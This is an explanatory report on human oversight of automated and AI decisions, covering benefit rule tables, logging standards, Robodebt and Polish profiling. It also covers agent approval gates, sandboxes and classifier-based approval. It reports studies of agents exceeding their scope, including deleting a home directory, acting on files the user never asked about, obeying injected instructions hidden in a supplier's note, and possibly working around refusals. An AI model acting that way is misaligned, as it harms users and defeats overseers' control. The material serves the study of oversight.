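The tools described so far don't force a reviewer to open the right document. Joan Petrie's reviewer can stop her housing benefit without asking for a payslip, and Tomas Novak's reviewer can do the same without reading the note of his phone call. An office can prevent this with a rule layer, which is ordinary software around the model that enforces fixed limits whatever the model outputs.

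Suppose the city council adopts the policy that "no one loses benefits without a proper human check". Programmers can't enforce that sentence until someone decides what its words cover. "Loses" should include reductions and stoppages, as well as claims that lapse because a renewal form is late. Otherwise people could lose money without anyone deciding that they should. "Without" has to mean that the check comes before the change takes effect. "Proper" is the hardest word to define. It should be defined by what the reviewer has to look at and write down, rather than by a minimum time per case, which would be easy to program but could be met by leaving the file open without reading it.

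### A rule table for the benefits office

The office could turn the policy into the following table. If several rows apply to a claim, staff must meet the requirements in every one.

| Condition | What the software may do alone | What people must do | Evidence they must open | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.70 and the records agree | Continue the payment | Check a random 100 claims a month | The whole file of each sampled claim | Payment continues |
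| Score of 0.70 or above, or any proposed cut | Put the claim in the queue | One reviewer decides and records a reason | Employment dates, latest payslip, all messages from the claimant | Payment continues, and a supervisor gets the claim after 10 working days |
| Two records conflict, whatever the score | Ask the claimant for the missing document | One reviewer decides after a reply or 14 days | Both records and any reply | As above |
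| Renewal form is late | Send a reminder | One reviewer phones the claimant, then decides | Earlier messages and call notes | As above |
| A reviewer proposes a stoppage, or cuts that exceed 600 euros in a year | Nothing | A second reviewer must agree | The same evidence, without the first reviewer's reasons | Payment continues |
| More than 12 stoppage recommendations in a day, twice the usual number | Hold the rest | A supervisor looks for a common cause | Ten of the held files | Payment continues |
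| The model or the feed of tax records is down | Pay the last confirmed amount | Staff assess urgent claims without a score | The whole file | Payment continues |

Because Petrie's records conflict, the software would ask her for a payslip or a leaving date, and she would keep her rent money while the office waited for her reply.

### Why the rules sit outside the model

The payment software is the best place to enforce these limits because every stop order has to go through it. It can refuse any order that lacks two reviewers' identifiers, a reason and a record of the documents they opened. The model has no account in the payment software, so it can't stop a payment, whatever score it gives. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German technology association, providers of high-risk systems must build in constraints that the system cannot override.

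Ordinary code blocks a faulty order every time, and staff can test each row of the table in advance. Retraining the model leaves the rules unchanged. A lawyer or a councillor can also read the table, but not a model's weights. An office that uses a language model could instead write the policy into the model's instructions, but if the model broke the rule in one case in 1,000, an office with 10,000 claims a month would treat about ten people wrongly each month.

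The rule layer still depends on the office's records. If Petrie had not yet sent in her declaration, the software would have found no conflict, and her claim would have reached a reviewer only because of its score.

### Legal rules, caps and second reviewers

Where the law gives a definite answer, the software should apply it before the model produces a score. In Novak's case, the software can simply compare his closing balance with the savings limit. But a mistake in such a rule affects every claimant it applies to. If a programmer used the highest balance of the month instead of the closing one, the office would wrongly disqualify every claimant whom an insurance payout briefly pushed over the limit. Questions such as exceptional hardship should go straight to a person.

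A cap on volume can reveal a fault before anyone knows which cases are wrong. Suppose the larger office usually gets 60 stoppage recommendations a day and sets a cap of 80. When the payroll change creates 500 phantom second jobs in a month, the daily average rises to 85, so the software would probably hit the cap within two days, however high the model's confidence scores were. In Petrie's smaller office, the same change would add only two or three recommendations a day, and the office might not reach its cap of 12 for weeks. The office's rule on conflicting records offers better protection. Staff can get around a cap on amounts by splitting a large cut into several small ones, so the table adds up all the cuts in a year.

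A second reviewer is the most expensive limit in the table. Petrie's reviewer proposes to stop 82 payments a month, 10 of them wrongly. Suppose a colleague checks all 82 and makes mistakes at the same rate, but independently. She would prevent seven or eight of the wrong stoppages and mistakenly clear about seven ineligible claimants. If a wrong stoppage costs 2,000 euros and a wrongly continued payment costs 500, the office avoids about 15,000 euros in losses and incurs about 3,600 in new ones. The extra reviews cost about 2,500 euros.

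That calculation fails if both reviewers believe the same phantom job is real, because the second review then adds costs without preventing anything. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's answer. Parallel review keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. A colleague who receives only proposed stoppages knows what the first reviewer decided, even if his reasons are hidden. To avoid this, the office could mix in some of the 38 claims he cleared, which would also reveal some of his wrong overrides.

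### What happens when nobody decides

A safe default is the outcome that applies when a reviewer is absent or a system fails. Suppose Petrie's office has no reviewers for a month and 120 claims are flagged, 80 of them correctly. Continuing every payment would cost 80 × 500 = 40,000 euros, and stopping them all would cost 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 euros. At these costs, stopping payments would be cheaper only if fewer than one flag in five were wrong. The council's policy would still forbid stopping them, rightly, because the loss of a home is irreversible.

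Continuing as before is not always safe when software fails. If hospital software fails to score a scan and no other step follows, nobody may read the scan. The MASAI breast-screening trial avoided this by using standard double reading in such cases.

### Changing the rules

Each version of the table needs a number, a start date, and the names of the people who proposed and approved it. Otherwise, nobody can tell later which rules applied to Petrie in May.

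Before changing a rule, staff can run the new version on past claims. Suppose they want the software to treat any wages filed after a claimant's stated leaving date as a conflict. A run on last year's 12,000 claims might show that the rule would have sent 300 more to a reviewer, which is 40 hours of work at eight minutes each. It might also show that 25 of those 300 claimants later won an appeal. The test can't show what reviewers would have decided. It also undercounts the benefit, because a wrong stoppage that nobody appealed looks like a correct one in the records. The office could then run the new version alongside the old one for a month without letting it affect payments.

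The office should keep some cases as permanent tests for every version. Petrie's claim must always reach a reviewer, for example, and Novak's must always pass the savings check. The office also needs a way to act quickly. It could let one supervisor tighten a rule the same day but require a test and a second approval to loosen one, since a rule that is too strict for a few days mostly makes extra work for staff.

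### Limits on what the office can ask of its reviewers

Software rules are little help to a reviewer who has too many files to review in the time available. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, adds limits on the organisation itself. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance.

The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, but it gives no numbers. At eight minutes a case, someone who reviews for five hours a day can handle 37 cases, so the software could stop assigning cases at that point. The safe default then determines who bears most of the cost of having too few reviewers, which is the office if payments continue after the quota runs out and claimants if payments stop. Managers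 also have to avoid treating the maximum as a target, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

The checklist also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without needing proof or risking reprisal. In Petrie's office, a one-day halt would delay about six stoppages, four of them correct, so four payments would wrongly continue for a day. If each costs 500 euros a month, or about 25 euros per working day, the halt costs about 100 euros. Another checklist item is task descriptions that explicitly allow overrides, but a written right may not be enough. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could officially override its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this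 because they feared scrutiny from above.

Under the checklist, organisations should have a documented tie-breaker for when two reviewers disagree and, if necessary, refer the decision to senior management. They should also reassess their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. Petrie's reviewer may have learned that late filings look like second jobs. If a new model handles late filings well but misreads parental leave, he will be looking for the wrong mistake. The threshold also needs checking, since a score of 0.70 from the new model may not mean the same thing as before.

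The EDPS warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, organisations should not deploy it until they have dealt with the problem. Petrie's reviewer overrides 32 percent of flags, so by the EDPS's standard, the office should fix its employment data or its model before it pays for a second reviewer.

### What a log has to record

If Petrie loses her flat, her lawyer may ask whether anyone looked at her payslips before the office stopped her benefit. The office would need its logs to answer. The AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified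 it.

More detail is available in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard that Europe's standards bodies circulated for comment. A log entry can contain the time, the source, a code for the type of event (such as an override), the data itself and a severity level. The draft also requires logs to let people trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk. In a benefits office, the score, the screen and the decision would need a shared case number. To reconstruct Petrie's case, a later reader would need:

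| Part of the record | Contents in Petrie's case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Her declaration and both employers' filings, as they stood that day |
| Processing | The model version, the score of 0.82, the threshold, the version of the rule table and the rows that applied |
| Review | What the screen showed, which documents the reviewer opened, and when |
| Decision | His identity, his decision, his reason and the documents he cited |
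| Second review | The colleague's separate answer, and who settled any disagreement |
| Effect | When the payment changed, when the letter went out, and the result of any appeal |

The log needs a copy of the inputs because the old employer may later correct its filings. Anyone who reopened the file after that would see one job and no reason for the stoppage. The log also needs the time of each step. If the reviewer recorded his decision at 10:02 and opened the payslip at 10:03, he did not base the decision on the payslip.

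A log could meet the European draft standard on the same subject without containing the answer to the lawyer's question. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it worked as approved and within its intended purpose. This definition covers the model more clearly than the reviewer. But the draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so an office could reasonably log the fact that nobody opened a payslip.

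How long logs are kept also matters, because an appeal over a lost home could easily start after the AI Act's six-month minimum has passed. When harm is irreversible, the draft would require logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Such detailed logs also let managers time every reviewer to the second. Managers who use them to press for faster work undermine the protections in the EDPS checklist.

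### The standards are still drafts

European companies can choose whether to follow these standards. But once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The details therefore matter even to companies that would prefer another method.

The two logging standards were nearly complete in June 2026. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents lists clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs; moving to a safe state; overload and conflict; testing for automation bias; and cases where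 real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

Comments on the European drafts may have less effect than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. The standards bodies then deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, providers could start relying on the standard before anyone has corrected the weaknesses that commenters found.

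A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight to all types of organisation. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) was open for comment until February 2026. An office like Petrie's has to write its own rules until the standards are final, and even afterwards it will have to decide for itself which documents its reviewers must open.

### How rules can backfire

Fixed rules give discretion to whoever writes them. If the rules require a payslip as evidence, a self-employed plumber can't provide one. The office can limit this problem by letting reviewers depart from the rules in the claimant's favour, as long as they record why. If a supervisor sees 30 exceptions for self-employed people in a month, the rule needs changing. The EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives and affected communities a say in how systems are designed, and the rule table is a good place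 to start because these groups can read it. Whoever writes the table still has a lot of power, but a claimant's adviser can challenge a published rule more easily than a reviewer's unspoken habit.

Reviewers can also click through mandatory steps without checking anything. A reviewer who must open the payslip can close it unread, much as the hiring manager in the ICO's case study clicked "reject" on candidates she had barely considered. The software could instead ask him to type in a fact from the required document, such as the last date the old employer paid Petrie or Novak's closing balance on 30 April. Someone can still copy a date without thinking, so the office should test whether this catches more errors, for example by planting known mistakes among real cases. It should also keep the list of mandatory documents short, because ten documents at 30 seconds each would take five of the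 reviewer's eight minutes.

Rules can make it harder to override the model than to accept its output. The EDPS checklist may have this effect because one of its items is a formal way to resolve disagreements between a person and a high-confidence system, which arise only when a reviewer overrides the model. If the model wrongly reports a second job with 97 percent confidence, a reviewer who spots the mistake may have to convince senior management, while one who misses it can move on to the next case. A better rule would let overrides in the claimant's favour take effect at once and have a supervisor check a sample of both overrides and acceptances afterwards.

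The rule table for Petrie's office makes overriding easier, since one reviewer can clear a claim but stopping a payment takes two. A reviewer in a hurry will therefore be tempted to clear claims. If a wrong stoppage is four times as bad as a wrongly continued payment, the rule is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than four wrongly continued payments for each wrong stoppage it prevents. In cancer screening, where a missed case can be the worse mistake, a hospital might instead require a second opinion before clearing a patient.

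## How do people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software, such as a database, an email account or a payment system, and that chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent may have its own account in the payment software, unlike the model that scores Joan Petrie's claim.

Suppose the larger benefits office discovers that it wrongly stopped 150 people's payments after the payroll change. Marta Lind, a caseworker, tells an agent to "repay everyone we cut off because of the payroll error". For each claimant, the agent finds the claim, reads the payment history, calculates the refund, drafts a letter, orders the payment and sends the letter, which adds up to 900 steps. Someone can check a score before anyone acts on it, but if the agent misreads a payment history, it orders the wrong payment, and the money may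 be gone before anyone looks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user is usually its overseer too. Lind wants the refunds finished, but she also has to look for reasons to interrupt them.

### A refund at the approval gate

An approval gate stops an automated process until a person permits the next step. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that first blocks every action on a list of forbidden ones, then lets through every action on a list of harmless ones, and asks a person about whatever remains. Whoever writes the lists sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the refunds, the result might be:

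| Proposed action | Can the office undo it? | Harm if wrong | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim, calculate a refund or draft a letter | Yes, or nothing has changed | Small | Allow |
| Send the standard letter to the address on file | No | Small | Allow |
| Refund a claimant up to 200 euros in total | Usually, by adjusting a later payment | Small | Allow, up to 3,000 euros a day |
| Refund more than 200 euros | With difficulty, once the claimant has spent it | Medium | Ask |
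| Pay into an account that is not on file | Often not | Large | Deny |
| Delete a claim | No | Large | Deny |

The software checks the forbidden list before the harmless one. If the agent finds new bank details in an email and proposes to send 150 euros there, the amount is on the harmless list but the account is on the forbidden one, so the software blocks the payment. The daily limit covers mistakes that nobody foresaw. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of such limits to reduce the damage a wrongly permitted action can do.

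Lind would need five hours to approve all 900 steps at 20 seconds each. If the gate requires her approval only for refunds above 200 euros, and there are 90 of those, she can spend 3 minutes and 20 seconds on each in the same five hours, which is long enough to open the payment history.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission far more often than this, and people stop reading the requests. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent. These figures alone don't prove that people have stopped reading, since a careful person would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

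In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work with an AI agent, and replaced one of the agent's requests for approval in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake would not harm them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with automatic checks. Still, low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

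Programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Seventy-seven percent said they look harder when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said he nearly stopped reviewing when he had three hours to deliver something.

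AI agents that act on their own can do permanent damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harm could not be fully undone. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because that symbol also stands for the directory. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run a routine installation script doesn't show what the script contains.

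Zhong and colleagues found that failures in the software that should restrain the agent played a part in 218 reports, while the user's review played a part in 105, so inattention is not the main cause. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many people use it without incident.

### Approving a plan

One remedy is to ask Lind once, before the agent starts, whether its plan is right. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or they may have more opinions about a plan than about a command. Either way, Lind could notice from the plan that the agent is going to repay all 500 people whose payments stopped, including the 350 who were ineligible.

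But she can't see from a plan that the agent will misread one claimant's payment history, and she has to rely on the agent to follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers saved time by trusting an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, though that trust was not always justified.

### Showing the effect

Even an accurate description of a step can hide what it does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are permitted, but sending the report would break the user's instruction.

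The researchers built a screen that states the combined effect: the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and this step would send it to the auditor. It also shows the user's original instruction and links to the steps that support the statement. They tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
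|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect, rather than making people infer it from the log, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

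The screen is also harder to justify when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the study, replacing the short description with the statement of effects would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours on review. That is worthwhile for large refunds, but not for reading a file. The benefit also depends on the statement being accurate, and in a separate test, the software that detects such effects missed 13 of 120 violations.

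Another way to show users the effects of an agent's actions is to let it act but hold its changes for review. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can undo the command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

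The benefits office could similarly hold all refunds until four o'clock and show Lind one line: "150 payments to 147 people, 88,200 euros". She would see that the agent was about to pay someone twice, which she could easily miss in 90 separate requests. This would delay refunds by a few hours. Holding actions for later review doesn't work for reading information, because nobody can make an agent or an outsider forget a secret. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file.

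### Sandboxes and standing permissions

A sandbox is a closed-off area that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Lind's agent could work on a copy of the payment records, with no connection to the bank. It could then calculate all 150 refunds without asking her anything, but it couldn't pay any of them.

Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that fitted the work badly. The sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks, and the software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off altogether. Even inside a sandbox, an agent can still destroy whatever it has access to. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but says they take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

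Users can also reduce permission requests by clicking "always allow". Wang, Li and Tian (2026) object in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that such clicks only ever widen what an agent may do. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let commands through, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

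Permissions that expire would reverse this drift. Lind could allow small refunds until Friday, or until the agent has made 150 of them, so the agent would not keep that authority for its next task. Users would get more requests, though, and a tired user may renew a permission as thoughtlessly as she first gave it. None of the studies described here tested expiry dates, but Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns permissions from past approvals, since someone who clicked "allow" 40 times may have been tired or in a hurry.

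Asking people to set rules in advance worked badly in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a model passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

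People who set rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked only 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for people who reviewed each request individually. The main reason is that 81 percent of the rules were "ask", so most decisions came back to the users, who then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting the rules also took time, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

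Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and may have been glad it did. Some people in the group with rules also joined after random assignment had ended. The experiment still shows that a rule set to "ask" doesn't reduce the number of decisions people have to make, and most people choose "ask" when they can't foresee the case.

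### Letting a model approve routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model for most approvals. According to Anthropic, fixed rules first allow actions that change nothing, such as reading files, and edits inside the user's project, which are easy to reverse. The second model, a classifier that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, checks the rest. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

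The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could lead it to approve something it otherwise wouldn't, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the system blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In the later experiment with paid testers, the system blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans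 in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, but an ordinary action on the wrong object is harder to recognise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

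| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved during the original tasks | The same actions, judged again with the vague request | The same actions, with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Stronger models did not reliably help. The problem was mostly missing information, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that neither the user nor any document had mentioned. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence on whose files the agent could touch, and where, the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 new runs with such sentences, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so an ordinary user's sentence would probably be less complete.

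Lind's instruction has the same weakness. "Everyone we cut off because of the payroll error" could include people who really had two jobs. She could instead write, "Repay only claimants whose case a reviewer has reopened and decided in their favour, and only for the months they missed." Writing this takes a minute and may prevent more wrong payments than another hour of approvals.

Automatic review also can't replace Lind's judgement on the cases it passes on. In Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Refusals can be unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on without asking, and couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. If Lind refuses a payment to a new bank account, she needs to be able to say whether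 she objects to the account or to paying that claimant at all.

### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Wang and colleagues compared 59 papers with 21 products, as of April 2026. Fifteen products asked for approval while the agent was running, but only 5 papers studied this. Eight papers proposed labelling data by how far the agent should trust it, but no product did so. The researchers conclude that academics have neglected the methods people use. That conclusion is fair for approval requests but less so for written rules, which 13 papers studied, more than any other method.

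They also argue that no company trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe, and take this as evidence that people are indispensable. Auto mode has since weakened that argument, because a model now makes most of the decisions by default when auto mode's fixed rules don't settle whether to allow an action.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked at 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They wanted a system that takes little effort from the user, states its rules precisely and enforces them with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None of the proposals fully met all three criteria. The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission often or to use an automatic reviewer that users could neither inspect nor adjust much. Unlike most of the proposals, the commercial agents let people change their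 permissions later. An office buying an agent today would therefore probably have to build its own gate like Lind's, in the software that the agent has to go through.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think better gates will not be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts such as trusting fluent text. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to people who may never have been trained as operators.

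The researchers want developers to build in pauses that make people think, for instance by having users record their own answer before they see the agent's, or by grouping related actions for one review. Employers should limit long sessions, have staff regularly do the task without the agent, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approving. By that standard, the office should give the 90 large refunds to a colleague with no deadline for finishing them.

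Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that many people do adapt, but by reading less.

Others think the problem is the tools, and that clearer explanations and better records would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that a tired person won't use better records, and that no screen can fix a workload that is too high. Hossain and colleagues' results support both sides. A better screen more than halved the rate of unsafe approvals, but people found it much more demanding than the simple one and still approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests.

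Nobody has demonstrated the more radical claim that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, and the training itself may depend on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals would reward agents for confident summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk, not as something they have observed.

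Their evidence for lasting harm is also weaker than their slogan implies. Much of it comes from self-reports and studies of other kinds of automation, and the research on doctors' loss of skill is mixed. The testers' decline from 17 to 5 percent happened within a single session, so it looks more like fatigue, which a break might cure, than lost ability. Fatigue and skill loss need different remedies, and automatic approval could reduce the first while worsening the second. If a model handled the small refunds, Lind would be less tired but would get less practice calculating what the office owes.

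## What has human review achieved in real programmes?

AI agents are too new to have much of a record, but simpler software has been scoring benefit recipients, patients, families and defendants for years. Public inquiries, lawsuits and randomised trials have examined how well people corrected it. The same four questions apply to each programme: what the software did, what the reviewer could see, what the reviewer could change, and what happened to the people affected.

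### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme involved no machine learning. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The software compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared when they claimed benefits, and prompted people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year.

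Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so this averaging could create a debt where none existed. Suppose a student earns 13,000 Australian dollars from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully declaring no income. When her earnings are averaged over 26 fortnights, she appears to earn 500 dollars in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above 100, the software calculates an overpayment of 200 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She receives a demand for 2,600 dollars, and possibly a 10 percent penalty.

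Before Robodebt, staff reviewed mismatches of this kind manually, examining about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, more than 14 times as many per year, and the predicted savings depended on staff not handling most of them. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some had to account for earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, about 40 percent of people made contact. At that rate, some 520,000 of the mismatches would have been settled by averaging, without any contact from the person.

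In the online version of Robodebt, which started in 2016, usually no reviewer could see or change anything. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people in this phase. The software sometimes counted earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Joan Petrie's nonexistent second job is a similar error, but her file reaches a reviewer.

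The EDPS gives a different account, in which staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices but processed many of them without proper review because managers set volume targets. This conflicts with the commission's finding that the department had designed the reviewer out of the online phase. The two accounts may partly describe different periods. The Australian Government's response to the commission cites figures of 220,439 reviews in the online phase and 681,292 and 247,459 in the two versions that followed, so the commission's finding covers about a fifth of the total. The EDPS's description might apply to some of the rest, but it treats the whole scheme as one system, so it is weak evidence that Robodebt's reviewers failed.

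Putting reviewers back would not have been enough either. In 2015, staff handled the cases in a manual version, but they still relied on employers' figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. A conscientious officer could have checked the division by 26 and found it correct, because the error was in the rule. An officer could correct that error only by obtaining the fortnightly pay records, as staff had done before. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", though more precisely the department removed the work of finding out what people had earned.

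Officials who could have stopped the scheme did not get accurate information about it. In 2014, the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. The department kept using averaging until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

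The government then cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money. The cost had passed 2.4 billion dollars by June 2026, when a court approved the latest settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The original budget package was supposed to save 1.7 billion dollars. People who had been pursued by debt collectors or had lost their tax refunds got their money back years late.

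The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations of how they work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so outside experts can examine them. It also wanted managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most, because anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the problem with averaging income.

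### Profiling job seekers in Poland

In Poland's job centres, an adviser took part in every case. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the process. The software took eight items, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from existing records. An adviser then asked 16 questions and chose the closest preset answer to each. The software added up the points for each answer to measure how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, then assigned a profile. About a third of people got the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes and usually left them with no help.

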